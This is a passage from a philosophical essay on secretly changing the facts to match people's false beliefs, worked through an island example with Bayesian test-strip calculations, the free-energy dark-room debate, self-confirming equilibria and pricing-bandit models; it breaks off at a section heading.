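# What is lost when the world is changed to match people's existing beliefs

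## Two ways to make a false belief true

The usual way to fix a false belief is to inform the believer, who then changes their mind. The other way is to leave the belief alone and change the facts until it is true. Philosophers have mostly encountered this second way while working on other questions, such as what knowledge requires or what makes a life go well. It is not obvious what, if anything, is wrong with changing the facts to fit a belief.

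Suppose the people of a small island hold three false beliefs. They think the water in their well is safe to drink untreated, but last week something got into it that will make them ill. They think the mail boat will come at noon, but its new winter timetable has it arriving at three. And they think the newcomers, a few families who settled there last month, are unreliable workers. The newcomers are good workers, but hardly anyone has hired them yet.

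Somebody who knows all this steps in before the islanders find out, secretly purifying each bucket that comes up from the well and getting the shipping company to move the boat to noon. Making the islanders right about the newcomers takes longer. The person makes sure the newcomers get only odd days of work at short notice, with whatever tools they can borrow, until they really do turn up late and leave jobs half done. Everything the islanders expected now happens, and nobody has told them anything.

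Fitting the world to a belief means changing the facts so that a belief someone already holds becomes or stays true. The arranger is whoever changes the facts.

The arranger has made the islanders' belief about the boat true. They thought it would come at noon, and it now does and will keep doing so without further effort from the arranger. Their belief about the well is still false. They believe the water is safe *untreated*, but it is safe only because the arranger treats it. The treatment makes a related belief true, that the water in the bucket will do no harm, but the arranger must repeat it with every bucket. To make the original belief true, someone would have to clean the well itself.

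Whether the islanders' belief about the newcomers is now true depends on what they mean by "unreliable". If they mean only how the newcomers have been working lately, it is true. But people who call a group unreliable are often describing its members' character, and would expect them to work badly even with steady hours and good tools. That belief is still false, and the islanders now have a good deal of experience that appears to support it.

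### Which side is at fault

The arranger seems to have got the direction of fit backwards. Direction of fit is about which side is at fault, and should change, when a state of mind and the world disagree. The standard illustration comes from Elizabeth Anscombe's book *Intention* (1957), though the term isn't hers. A man goes round town with a shopping list, and a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. Suppose the list and the detective's record both say "butter", but the man has put margarine in his basket. He has failed to follow his list, and it would be absurd for him to fix that by changing the word to "margarine". The detective has made a mistake in her record, so she should change the word. Desires and intentions are like the shopping list and have a world-to-mind direction of fit, while beliefs are like the record and have a mind-to-world direction of fit.

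Someone who deliberately changes the world to match a belief treats a record as if it were a shopping list. In Anscombe's story, the detective recording a man's shopping would write "butter", notice that he has picked up margarine, and swap the tubs while he looks for his wallet. Something has plainly gone wrong, even though her client is paying for an accurate record and her record is now accurate.

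Despite the comparison with a shopping list, the arranger matches the world to the islanders' beliefs, not their wishes. They may find noon a very inconvenient time for a boat. If they had believed that a safe well was poisonous, the same policy would have required the arranger to poison it.

Direction of fit settles less than one might hope, because philosophers who accept it disagree about what sort of claim it is. Konek and Levinstein, in *The Foundations of Epistemic Decision Theory*, read it as a claim about value. On their reading, an action is good to the extent that it makes the world satisfy our desires, and a belief is good, as a belief, to the extent that it is accurate. A belief is no better for having caused its own accuracy. In their example, God believes that there is light when there is none yet. That belief has no value as a belief, even if it causes the light, but once there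 is light it has the same value as any true belief. This reading is rather favourable to the arranger, because the islanders' belief about the boat had no value while the boat was due at three and now has as much as any other true belief.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Aim of Belief* gives a stricter formula, that beliefs should change to fit the world "and not vice versa". That last phrase seems to forbid what the arranger does, but it may only be advice to believers. On that reading, someone who goes to the quay at noon and finds no boat should change their mind about the boat rather than insist that the boat is wrong. The islanders never break this rule, because they never find the quay empty.

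*An Evaluative Norm for Belief* (2016) argues for a milder norm, that we would do well to believe the truth, and against accounts on which truth governs what we ought to believe or what we may believe. An islander who believes there is a boat at noon does well by that standard, no matter who moved the boat. So anyone who wants to condemn the arranger using only direction of fit has to defend a norm about how belief and world come to match, which the more modest versions of the idea don't include.

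The idea also has critics. In 1994 the philosopher Michael Smith tried to replace the metaphor with a description of how minds work. Roughly, a belief tends to go away when the person has a perception to the contrary, while a desire tends to stay and push the person to act. *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire* (Sobel and Copp, 2001) responds with counterexamples. An experienced driver sees what looks like a puddle on a hot dry road and has no tendency to think the road is wet. A man looks at enormous black clouds, agrees that it looks like rain, and remains sure it will stay dry. A football fan stops wanting her team to win as soon as it starts losing, though on Smith's account her desire ought to stay. Counting only the perceptions a person accepts would handle the driver, who takes the puddle for an illusion, but accepting a perception is already a belief, so the account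 would be using belief to explain belief.

This is a serious objection to defining belief and desire by their direction of fit, but it weakens the point about the detective much less. Sobel and Copp grant that beliefs and desires answer to different norms, and Konek and Levinstein, who rely on Anscombe's story, say they do not intend it as a definition.

### What it is not

Fitting the world is easy to run together with some other ways of dealing with a person who is wrong.

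The plainest of these is to change the belief. Telling the islanders about the timetable would do this, and so would drugging them until they thought the boat came at three, though that would be much nastier. Neither changes when the boat comes. An arranger instead changes the boat's timetable to match what the islanders already believe. Every islander goes on thinking exactly what he or she thought before, so it would be odd to accuse an arranger of brainwashing.

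Someone who falsifies the evidence for a belief changes neither the belief nor the fact it is about. Suppose the boat still comes at three and a meddler puts all the village clocks back three hours, or suppose a doctor blames the fish for illness caused by bad water. The islanders are still wrong in both cases, and in the second they are still ill. This is a familiar kind of deception. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* sets out a definition on which deceiving means intentionally causing someone to acquire or keep a false belief by bringing about evidence for it. The evidence requirement excludes cases like Andrew's, who makes Ben believe in English vampires by operating on Ben's brain. On this definition Andrew has not deceived Ben, though he has done something terrible to him.

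By that definition, the boat case involves no deception about when the boat comes, because no false belief about it remains. In the well case, the arranger has changed the facts by making the water in the bucket safe. But the arranger has also produced misleading evidence, because seeing healthy drinkers keeps the islanders believing something false about the untreated well. Whether this is deception depends on the arranger's purpose. An arranger who purifies the water to keep the islanders believing in the well deceives them, but one who only wants to prevent illness and doesn't care what anybody thinks about wells probably does not.

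Nozick (1974), in *The Experience Machine*, imagined a machine that simulates a life by stimulating the brain of a person floating in a tank. She seems to be writing a great novel or making a friend, and she doesn't know she is in the tank. The islanders in the example meet a real noon boat and can send a letter on it, but an islander in the machine would only seem to meet the boat.

A later example of Nozick's, from 1989, comes closer to the island. A man takes pride in his art, but the critics and friends who praise it are only pretending and snicker behind his back. Nozick thinks the man wants their admiration to be real. An arranger could work on the critics and friends until they truly admired the art, so that the man's belief was true and his pleasure was based on fact. Nozick might still not be satisfied, because in the same passage he says the value lies in our connection with reality,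 not simply in having true beliefs. The arranger clearly makes the man's belief true, but it is much harder to say whether this also gives him that connection.

### How the cases vary

"Fitting the world to a belief" covers many kinds of conduct, and a verdict on one case may not apply to another. It matters who does the arranging. It may be a single meddler, an institution such as the shipping company, or a machine that doses each bucket on its way up. It may also be someone the believer never suspects, like the hidden helper discussed in *Anti-Luck Virtue Epistemology* (Pritchard 2012), who adjusts the temperature of a room to match a broken thermometer. Sometimes nobody sets out to arrange anything, because the belief itself leads people to act in ways that make it true, as would happen if the islanders, believing the newcomers unreliable, refused them steady work.

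The person who holds the belief can also be the one who changes the world to match it, and then it is unclear whether she had a belief in the first place. Suppose an islander announces "I'll have that boat here by noon" and goes to pressure the shipping company. Anscombe's test, as the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports it, is whether it makes sense to ask her why. If it does, and she can answer that she wants her post before lunch, she has expressed an intention and not merely made a prediction. People change the world to match their intentions all the time, and no one thinks this needs a defence. The cases are puzzling when she simply thought that the boat came at noon, and changed the timetable so that she wouldn't have been wrong.

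The cases also differ in what the believer can know. Islanders who learn about the timetable change will go on believing in the noon boat, now with a better reason, but they will stop believing that the well is safe untreated if they learn about the buckets. So the arranger can be open about the boat but has to keep quiet about the well if the islanders are to go on trusting it. Nozick built an intermediate possibility into the later version of his machine, where people choose to enter and afterwards do not remember choosing. An islander might likewise agree to have the facts fitted to her beliefs and then forget that she had agreed.

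The arranger may change the world to match one belief or try to match them all. An islander whose only matched belief is about the mail boat still gets rained on when she expected sun, and has as much practice at being wrong as anyone else. Life is very different for an islander whose every expectation comes true. But no arranger can make every belief true. An arranger cannot change what time the boat came last year or make a wrong sum right, and if one islander expects the only boat at noon and another expects it at two, at least one of them will be wrong.

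Finally, fittings differ in how much they affect other people. Purifying a bucket affects only the person who drinks from it, and it benefits her. Moving a boat to an earlier sailing is less innocent, since the crew has to get up earlier and somebody on the mainland may have been counting on the later one. The newcomers are affected most, because the fact that had to change was about them, and the arranger changed it by making their working lives worse. Miracchi and Carter, in *Refitting the Mirrors*, object on ethical as well as theoretical grounds to treating action as essentially a matter of bending the world to one's mind. The newcomers' case makes it easy to see why someone would worry about that view.

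### Two charges against the arranger

One complaint is that surprise, correction and learning disappear. An islander who goes to the quay at noon and finds no boat wastes an afternoon, but she learns when the boat comes, and perhaps also that her brother is unreliable about timetables. If the arranger moves the boat to noon to match her belief, she learns neither. This can happen even if nothing is wrong with her mind. In Smith's terms, her beliefs may be ready to give way to a contrary perception, but the arranger ensures that she doesn't have one.

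The obvious answer to this complaint is that she is no longer mistaken about the boat, so it is hard to see why she should miss being corrected. The complaint succeeds only if she loses something else. She might lose the chance to discover another mistake that the first would have revealed, or the ability to cope when the arranger stops. Being right in this way might also be worth less than it seems.

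The other complaint is that it harms third parties, meaning anyone other than the believer and the arranger whose circumstances change. The newcomers have lost wages and gained a bad reputation that their recent work now supports. But keeping people from steady work and decent tools is wrong whatever anybody believes about them, which raises the question of what the islanders' belief has to do with it. Part of the answer must be that the arranger could have used the ordinary remedy and told the islanders that the newcomers were good workers, which would not have harmed the newcomers.

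## What evidence can still teach when every prediction comes true

We can partly calculate whether the arranger stops the islanders learning. Suppose one islander, less sure of the well than her neighbours, owns a box of test strips. Her credence (degree of confidence, from 0 to 1) that the water is safe untreated is 0.7. A strip reads clean 95% of the time on safe water and 20% of the time on unsafe water, and otherwise reads dirty. She knows these rates and correctly believes that an error on one strip doesn't make an error on another more likely.

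### Testing the well

How far a reading should move her depends on its likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the reading is if the well is safe than if it is unsafe. For a clean reading this is 0.95/0.20, or 4.75. For a dirty reading it is 0.05/0.80, or 1/16. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a credence on new evidence, is easiest to use with odds:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

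A credence of 0.7 means odds of 7 to 3 that the well is safe. If nobody is treating the water, one dirty reading divides those odds by 16, which lowers her credence to about 0.13. So a single strip could change her mind. Since the well really is unsafe, she would have an 80% chance of getting a dirty reading on her first try, and less than a 1% chance of getting three clean readings in a row.

But the arranger purifies every bucket before she dips a strip in it, so her strips nearly always read clean. This is what happens if the first three do:

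| Clean readings so far | Her credence that the well is safe | Surprisal of one more clean reading |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.700 | 0.46 bits |
| 1 | 0.917 | 0.17 bits |
| 2 | 0.981 | 0.10 bits |
| 3 | 0.996 | 0.08 bits |

Surprisal is the negative logarithm of the probability a person gave to what then happened. It is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2, so an event she gave a probability of a half has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one she gave a quarter has 2 bits. Before any testing, she gave a clean reading a probability of 0.725 (0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.20), so a dirty reading, at 0.275, would have had a surprisal of 1.86 bits. After three strips, she is almost certain of something false, and little that happens at the well surprises her.

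She has applied Bayes' rule correctly, but her figure of 20% is wrong. With the arranger at work, a strip reads clean 95% of the time even if the well is unsafe. The true likelihood ratio is therefore 0.95/0.95 for a clean reading and 0.05/0.05 for a dirty one. Both equal 1, so neither reading should change her odds. An islander who knew about the purifying would stay at 0.7 however many strips she used, and one who found out after three clean readings should go back to 0.7.

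This assumes that the arranger would purify the buckets whatever state the well was in. If she learned that the arranger had started purifying them last week, after seeing something fall into the well, her credence should drop far below 0.7. It would drop because of the arranger's reasons, as the strips would still give her no evidence about the well.

The arranger's opinion has moved a long way, from 0.7 to 0.996, but what she sees no longer depends on the state of the well. *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators* (Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) uses a standard measure of this dependence to build curiosity into computer programs. The measure is the expected surprisal of a program's next observation, minus the surprisal that would remain even if the workings of its surroundings were known. For a strip in untreated water, the islander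 should expect 0.85 bits of surprisal, of which 0.42 would remain if she already knew the state of the well, because strips are sometimes wrong. The difference, 0.43 bits, is what she can expect to learn about the well. With every bucket purified, the expected surprisal is 0.29 bits and all of it comes from the strips' errors, so she can expect to learn nothing about the well.

A surprising reading isn't always informative, either. *Modeling the arousal potential of epistemic emotions using Bayesian information gain* splits the surprisal of any observation into the amount it changes a person's beliefs and a remainder. In untreated water, a dirty first reading has a surprisal of 1.86 bits, of which 1.03 measure the change in an islander's belief about the well. For an islander who knows about the arranger, a dirty reading is much more surprising, at 4.32 bits, but she should attribute it to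 a bad strip and leave her belief about the well unchanged.

The strips still work as tests of the water in the bucket. If the arranger oversleeps one morning, a strip will probably show it. The boat is different from the well because the arranger has changed the timetable itself. An islander who sees the boat come in at noon has good evidence that it now comes at noon, and if the company moved it back to three, she would find out the same day. The newcomers are more like the well. A good worker with odd days and borrowed tools may turn up late about as often as a bad one, so the islanders may learn very little about anyone's character by watching them arrive.

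A suspicious islander does somewhat better. Suppose she thinks that, if the well is unsafe, there is a one in ten chance that someone is secretly purifying the water in the buckets. She then assigns a probability of 0.7 to a safe well, 0.27 to an unsafe well that nobody is treating, and 0.03 to an unsafe well with secret treatment. Clean readings soon rule out the untreated unsafe well, but they cannot distinguish a safe well from a secretly treated one, because both produce clean readings equally often. Her confidence that the well is safe therefore cannot rise above about 0.96, even after a thousand test strips. To tell these two possibilities apart, she needs evidence that the arranger does not control, such as a sample from a jar she lowers into the well herself.

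### What free information is worth

Suppose the islanders are about to lay a pipe from the well to the school, and nobody will purify the water in it. A filter would cost 10 units. If they leave it out and the well is unsafe, the illness will cost 100. The islander with the strips has a credence of 0.7 that the well is safe, so she puts the expected cost of leaving out the filter at 30 and would fit one. Should she test the well before deciding, given that testing costs her nothing?

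It seems obvious that she should, but philosophers took some time to explain why. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell 2024) recounts that A. J. Ayer asked in 1957 why anyone betting on a horse should prefer a probability based on more evidence, if one based on less is just as correct relative to its own evidence. I. J. Good replied in 1967 with a three-page note proving that, for someone who maximises expected utility (the value of each outcome weighted by its probability), looking at free evidence before choosing is never worse in expectation than choosing straight away. Frank Ramsey had reached a similar result in an unpublished note in the 1920s, Janina Hosiasson published a closely related argument in 1931, and L. J. Savage proved a version in 1954.

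The proof depends on one inequality. Write g(k, j) for what act j contributes to expected utility through the cases where the evidence comes out as k. Then

Σₖ maxⱼ g(k, j) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ g(k, j)

The left side is for a person who looks first and picks the best act for each result, and the right side is for a person who has to pick one act for all results. The first person can't do worse, because she can still pick the same act every time. If the water is untreated, the islander would leave out the filter after a clean reading, which adds 6 to her expected cost (a 0.06 chance that the well is unsafe and the strip misses it, times 100). She would fit the filter after a dirty reading, which adds 2.75. Her total is 8.75, compared with 10 without the strip, so a free strip is worth 1.25 to her.

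The gain disappears if the same act is best whatever the evidence is. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, adds the case where the person is already certain of the result. An islander who knows that every bucket is purified will have a credence of 0.7 whether the strip is clean or dirty, and will fit the filter either way, so the free test has zero value for her.

An islander who doesn't know how the strips behave is worse off for testing. She works out that a strip is worth 1.25, uses one, and very probably gets a clean reading. Her credence that the water is clean is then 0.917, so her expected loss from going without a filter is about 8.3. That is less than the filter's price, so she leaves it out and the children fall ill. If she had never tested the water, they would have been fine. This is consistent with Good's theorem, which concerns what people should expect given their own probabilities,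 because hers were wrong about how the strips would behave.

The theorem also assumes that observing something does not alter it. Skyrms illustrates this with a film in which Costello has to keep a match dry, and assures Abbott that it must be dry because he lit it a little while ago to make sure. An arranger who makes true whatever the islanders believe would break this assumption too. If the well were safe, a strip would still have a 5% chance of reading dirty, and the islander would then think the well was probably unsafe. The arranger would have to poison the well to make that belief true. A free test could therefore have a negative value, even though the strip itself did nothing to the water.

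Good's argument requires little beyond this. Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, extended it to evidence that leaves a person unsure what she saw, as when she reads a strip in bad light. Skyrms dropped nearly every assumption about the evidence, but kept the condition that the person regards the coming change in her beliefs as learning. Formally, if she supposes that her later credence in something will be 0.9, her current credence in it, given that supposition, should be 0.9.

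So the islander cannot expect her credence to rise. An ordinary strip in untreated water will raise it from 0.7 to 0.917 with probability 0.725, or lower it to 0.127 with probability 0.275, which averages to 0.7. Suppose instead that she has agreed to let the arranger purify the buckets and will forget agreeing, like the people who enter the later version of Nozick's machine. Before she forgets, she can work out that a single strip will bring her credence to 0.88 on average. She can therefore expect to become more confident, even though she has no more reason to trust the well than she had before.

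### A dark, quiet room

The islander at the well is hardly ever surprised. According to one ambitious theory in neuroscience, that is roughly what living things are for. The free-energy principle, which the neuroscientist Karl Friston developed, holds that organisms survive by keeping down a quantity called free energy. *Toward AI That Understands Self and Others* (2026) gives the usual formula:

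F = D[q(s) ‖ p(s|o)] − ln p(o)

Here o is what the creature's senses register, s is its cause in the world, p is the creature's model of how causes and sensations go together, and q is the creature's current guess about the cause. D measures how far that guess is from what the model implies, given the sensation. The last term is surprisal. Because D is never negative, free energy is never less than surprisal, so a creature that keeps free energy low also keeps surprisal low.

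A creature can do this by improving its guess, which shrinks D, or by acting, which changes what it senses next. Lundh (2026), in *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior*, a review of the textbook of that name, gives everyday examples. Someone who mistakes a frog for an apple looks more closely and changes her mind. Someone who is too warm opens a window, changing the world to suit her. The theory treats both as ways to close a gap between model and world, so changing the facts to fit a belief has an unusually natural place in it.

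If the aim is to reduce prediction error, though, it seems easier for a creature to find a dark, silent room and stay in it, because nothing unexpected would happen there. Animals plainly do not live like this. Friston, Thornton and Clark discussed why in *Free-energy minimization and the dark-room problem* (2012), which they wrote as a conversation between a physicist, an information theorist and a philosopher.

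Sun and Firestone point out in *The Dark Room Problem* (2020) that hunger in a dark room is very easy to predict, so a drive to predict well gives a hungry person no reason to leave. They quote the philosopher Colin Klein, who imagines lying there with his eyes shut, correctly forecasting that he will get hungrier and hungrier and then die. Saying that a hungry person would want food doesn't help, because the theory was supposed to explain wanting in terms of prediction.

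Friston replies that a dark room is unsurprising only to a creature that expects one. He distinguishes the entropy (surprisal averaged over time) of the sensations alone, H(s), from their entropy relative to a model, H(s|m). In the dark, H(s) is low because nothing varies, but H(s|m) can be high. If a creature's model gives silent darkness a probability of 0.01 at any moment, each moment has a surprisal of 6.6 bits, however uniform the darkness is. Friston compares it to turning up for a football match and finding the ground empty. Creatures that evolved in a varied world expect one and will leave the room, while some cave animals, which evolved in the dark, will stay.

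This works only if the expectation of variety survives a long stay in the dark. A person who learned from experience would expect more dark after a month of it. So the reply needs predictions that don't change with the evidence and that make the creature act until they come true. That sounds a lot like Michael Smith's description of a desire. Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark accept something close to this in *Controlled Optimism* (2020). They hold that creatures make optimistic predictions, such as that their blood sugar will be adequate even in a famine, and then act to fulfil them. On their view there is no essential difference between a goal and a belief, and whether a creature acts to fulfil a prediction or revises it depends on how confident it is that it can make the prediction come true. A child who expects to be a maths whiz may study until she is one, or may discover that she isn't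 very good and revise her expectation.

Baltieri and Buckley (2019) use a computer simulation to reach a compatible view in *The dark room problem in predictive processing and active inference*. They attribute the paradox mainly to the assumption that an agent's model of the world must be accurate. A creature can predict a full stomach in order to get one, rather than to describe the current state of its stomach.

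Sun and Firestone, in *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, reply that a prediction counts as optimistic only if it is about something the creature wants, so an appeal to optimistic predictions is still an appeal to desire. They also point out that pessimistic predictions can lead people to prevent what they predict. A man who expects to drink too much tonight, for example, may leave most of his cash at home. If predictions drove people to fulfil them, we would expect him to drink more, and the friends he had warned to help him do so.

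### Has surprise changed its meaning?

A broader complaint, which Thornton had already made in the 2012 conversation, is that these replies save the theory by redefining surprise. He describes four robot cameras at a football match, all built to reduce surprise. They differ only in how they calculate probabilities. When a pink blob appears, one crashes into a barrier while trying to sharpen the blob's edges, another does nothing, a third wanders off and settles in front of a tartan flag, and the fourth detects an elephant on the pitch and flees. If a theorist may choose the probabilities freely, almost any behaviour can count as reducing surprise.

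Friston replied that evolution restricts the choice, since creatures with bad models die out. He readily admitted some tautology, which he compared to the one in natural selection. Sun and Firestone were not satisfied, and compared the theory to behaviourism. When Noam Chomsky pointed out that people talk to themselves without any reward, B. F. Skinner answered that they must find it rewarding. Likewise, they argue, the claim that people leave dark rooms because they predict they will is either false or so flexible that it explains nothing.

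This seems right about explanations that supply the expectation only after seeing the behaviour. It is less damaging if someone fixes the expectation beforehand. Once an islander has given a dirty strip a probability of 0.275, nobody can later decide that the reading was unsurprising to her. Van de Cruys and colleagues claim that their theory lets one fix expectations in advance like this after specifying the organism and its surroundings, though specifying a human being well enough to predict charitable donations would take a lot of work.

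In *Curious Inferences* (2020), Seth, Millidge and colleagues give a different reason to leave the room. To keep prediction error low over a long period, a creature has to learn how the world works, which may mean accepting more error now. They replace free energy with *expected* free energy, which covers a sequence of future actions and observations. It includes a term for information gain, so an action scores better the more the creature expects it to change its beliefs. This term favours going outside, at least until there is nothing left to learn.

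Sun and Firestone agree that someone might leave a dark room for this reason. But they ask how long the long run is, since the result would differ over a day, a lifetime and the history of a species. They also doubt that gaining information explains enough of what people do. People reread poems they know by heart, and a dying person may take the exciting trip they have always put off, with little time left to use what they learn. Seth and colleagues concede that their approach may not explain poetry or rollercoasters in detail, and call the free-energy principle a framework rather than a testable hypothesis.

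*The Problems with Prediction* divides the dark-room problem into two questions, why a creature does not shut out all stimulation and why it plays and explores. It cites two critics, Gershman and Daw, who ask whether a person who has been poor all her life should refuse a winning lottery ticket because wealth would be so unexpected. An expectation of variety might explain why she would leave a dark room without explaining why she should take the money.

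Some recent experiments show that avoiding surprise and seeking information can lead to very different results. Furutanpey and Dustdar compared several learning programs on two small simulated grids, with 15 runs of each. In a maze with a single exit, a program rewarded for staying in familiar states reached the exit in only about 1% of attempts, even in its best stretch. Two programs rewarded for curiosity reached it every time in their best stretches. On the other grid, the task was to catch butterflies that flew about at random, so their movements were always surprising but there was nothing to learn from them. One of the curious programs caught 1.7 butterflies per attempt, fewer than the 2.3 caught by a program moving at random, while the surprise-avoiding program caught 2.7.

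The paper's own program seeks only surprise it can learn to explain. It did reasonably well on both grids, reaching the exit in 79% of attempts at its peak, but that had fallen to 4% by the end of training. Once it had learned the maze, it had no further reason to go to the exit. This doesn't refute Friston's point about evolved creatures, because none of these programs started with a built-in expectation of a varied world. But it does support Sun and Firestone's suspicion that curiosity alone can't replace wanting something.

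### When the purifying stops

Both sides of the debate over the free-energy principle agree that a person may have to accept more surprise today to predict better tomorrow. The islander's strips show what happens when someone does the opposite. Suppose the arranger leaves after the islander's third clean reading. Four in five strips will now read dirty, but she gives a dirty reading a probability of only about 0.05. The next strip has an average surprisal of 3.4 bits for her, compared with 1.6 for an islander who had never tested and 0.8 for one who had tested untreated water once and got a dirty reading. That dirty reading would have been an unpleasant surprise, but it would have prepared her better than three clean readings with the arranger did.

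She can recover if she is still using strips. Two dirty readings in a row would bring her credence just below a half, and a third would lower it to about 0.06. But if Charles Peirce was right that inquiry begins only with real doubt, someone with a credence of 0.996 is unlikely to keep testing, and a false theory of the well could last a lifetime while the arranger stays.

Walters (2025), in *Prediction and the Goal of Understanding*, imagines a more extreme case, called a transparent* room. Its occupant deals with the real world, and every prediction she makes comes true without effort. She seems to understand everything, yet something about her situation is unsettling. Walters attributes this to people's innate expectation that the world will not stay uniform. The room cannot fulfil all her expectations, because one of them is that something unexpected will happen.

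This proves that such a room is impossible only if the occupant has that expectation, and an arranger could still make a great many of her other beliefs true. But the expectation is sensible, and it gives her a way to find out whether someone is arranging things. Suppose an islander makes 100 unrelated predictions and has a credence of 0.9 in each. She should expect about ten of them to fail. If nobody is interfering and her credences are about right, the chance that all 100 come true is about 1 in 38,000. Even if she initially thought there was only a 1 in 10,000 chance of an arranger who would make them all come true, she should now think it about 79% likely that there is one. She may instead conclude that her credences were too low, and that she is a much better judge of boats, wells and people than she had realised.

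## Which mistakes survive when experience always agrees

The boat comes at noon, as the islanders expected, because the arranger found out what they expected and asked the shipping company to match it. An islander who decides that she was right because she is a good judge of boats has replaced her old mistake with a new one about why she was right.

Suppose she also thinks that the boat comes at noon because the mainland post office finishes sorting at ten, that it would come then whatever anyone on the island expected, and that nobody is arranging her surroundings. The post office's sorting does not determine when the boat comes. If the islanders had expected the boat at one, it would now come at one. Her belief that nobody is arranging her surroundings was true until the arranger made it false by secretly making another belief true. She may never have put that belief into words, but she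 relies on it whenever she takes a correct prediction as a sign of good judgement.

A thorough arranger could also make some of the islander's beliefs about causes true, by getting the post office to finish sorting at ten and the boat to wait for it. The sorting really would then explain the boat's timing, but she would be wrong about why the sorting finishes at ten, which she puts down to the postmaster's love of early mornings. The arranger could make the postmaster love early mornings too, but however far back this went, her explanation would still leave out the arranger who began it. An islander with no opinions about why boats come when they do would avoid most of these mistakes.

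The mistakes matter partly because people choose what to do based on what they believe would happen if they did it. An islander who trusts her well may visit the next island, where nobody purifies the water, and drink from a well just like it. A farmer deciding whether to give a newcomer a permanent job needs to know how newcomers would work with regular hours and decent tools, but he has only seen them work odd days.

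### What no arranger can make true

An arranger cannot change the past, and doctoring last winter's harbour log would only falsify the evidence. Many beliefs that seem to be about the present are also partly about the past. An islander who thinks that the newcomers have *always* been unreliable is still wrong after the arranger has made them unreliable.

An arranger can't change mathematical facts either, but can hide a mistake in arithmetic. Suppose a shopkeeper thinks that 17 crates of 6 bottles make 112 bottles, when they make 102. The arranger slips ten extra bottles into the crates, and she counts 112. Her prediction about the count has come true, but 17 times 6 is still 102, and she is now also wrong in believing that every crate holds 6 bottles.

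The arranger also cannot make everyone right if people disagree about the world they share. If the islanders split evenly over a yes-or-no question, the arranger can make only half of them right. With three such questions, and answers that are independent of one another, only about one islander in eight will be right on all three, however the arranger settles the facts. With ten questions, it is about one in a thousand. To make everybody right about everything, the arranger needs people who already agree, or has to give each of them a separate world.

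### After the arranger leaves

If the arranger leaves the island, the boat keeps coming at noon until the company changes the timetable, but the water in the buckets becomes unsafe the same day. As her surprisal figures showed, the islander with the test strips will then have a week of results she doesn't expect.

The newcomers will keep turning up late even though nobody is now making sure that they get only odd days and borrowed tools. The islanders have seen them turn up late for months, so a farmer will offer a newcomer an odd day at most. The newcomer, who still has to go round borrowing a spade, will turn up late again, and the islanders will not find out whether newcomers could do better.

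Economists call a situation like this a self-confirming equilibrium. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Levine and Fudenberg 1993) defines it as one in which each player does what is best given his or her beliefs about how the others would play, and those beliefs are correct about everything that happens in the course of play. The beliefs can still be wrong about how the others would respond to a move that nobody makes. However often the players repeat the equilibrium, they never see anything that contradicts their beliefs. This is a weaker condition than Nash equilibrium, in which each player's strategy is best given the others' actual strategies.

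Suppose a newcomer hired for odd days is worth 5 a day to the farmer after wages. The farmer believes that a newcomer with a permanent job would be just as late and harder to get rid of, and so worth only 2. In fact, the newcomer would work well and be worth 9. The farmer offers odd days, gets the lateness and the 5 he expected, and never learns that a permanent job would have brought him 9.

Fudenberg and Levine (2008) compare this trap with a problem that Robert Lucas raised about economic policy. A government may adopt a new policy because it is wrong about how people will respond, but their responses then give it evidence of the mistake. In a bad self-confirming equilibrium, a mistaken belief leads the players to choose an action that produces no evidence against that belief. They escape only if they experiment enough with actions they think are worse.

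This puts the newcomers at a disadvantage, because experience corrects undeserved good opinions more readily than undeserved bad ones. A farmer who thinks too well of them will hire them and discover his mistake, while one who thinks too badly of them won't hire them and so won't learn that he is wrong.

### A seller who never tries the better price

A player can fall into this trap without a second player who has beliefs of their own. In *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, Rothschild (1974) compared a shop that doesn't know its customers to a gambler at a two-lever slot machine who has to pull a lever to learn what it pays.

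Suppose an islander sells honey to boat passengers, each of whom buys one jar or none. She knows from long experience that half of them buy at 1.00, so she makes 0.50 per passenger (ignoring the cost of the honey). She wonders about charging 1.40. Her credence is 0.4 that 45% of passengers would pay that, which would earn her 0.63 per passenger, and 0.6 that only 25% would, which would earn her 0.35. Her expected earnings at 1.40 are therefore 0.462 per passenger, so she stays at 1.00. In fact 45% would pay 1.40. She makes 0.13 less per passenger than she could for as long as she keeps the stall, while her sales at 1.00 keep matching her expectations.

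Good's theorem about free evidence doesn't imply that she should try the higher price, because each passenger she tries it on costs her 0.038 in expectation. Trying it on fifty passengers would usually settle the question, at an expected cost of 1.90, which she could expect to earn back from the next fifty or so. She should experiment if plenty of passengers are coming, but probably not if the boat is about to stop for the winter and the honey won't keep.

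A seller can experiment exactly as much as she ought to and still never discover the better price. *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies* (Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi, 2010) credits this finding to Rothschild, who considered a seller with a fixed list of prices who cares less about later profits than earlier ones. Even if 45% of the honey seller's passengers would pay 1.40, there is a 17% chance that the first three she tries will all refuse. Her credence that the higher price is better would then fall from 0.4 to about 0.21. If she is impatient enough, it is rational for her to go back to 1.00, where she will never get the further evidence about 1.40 that could correct her mistake.

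Even with a wider choice of prices, a seller may keep a mistaken belief about her customers. In an example from Harrison and colleagues, a seller can charge anything from 0.50 to 1.50. The chance that a customer buys at price p is either 1.4 − 0.9p or 0.8 − 0.3p, and the seller doesn't know which. The best price is 0.78 if customers are the more price-sensitive kind and 1.33 if they are the less sensitive kind. But at a price of 1.00, half of customers buy in either case, so a sale has a likelihood ratio of 1 and doesn't help her tell which kind she has.

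If a seller's credence is two-thirds that customers are the less price-sensitive kind, the best price for her next sale is 1.00. She learns nothing from charging it, so she keeps charging it and gives up 6% or 8% of the profit she could have made, depending on which kind they are. She can also get stuck this way if she starts with a credence of a half and always charges the best price for the next sale. If customers are the less sensitive kind, her credence is certain to drift to two-thirds and stay there. If they are the more sensitive kind, the paper's formula gives a one in two chance of that happening. Her overall chance of getting stuck, judged from her starting credence, is therefore three in four.

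### When experiments help

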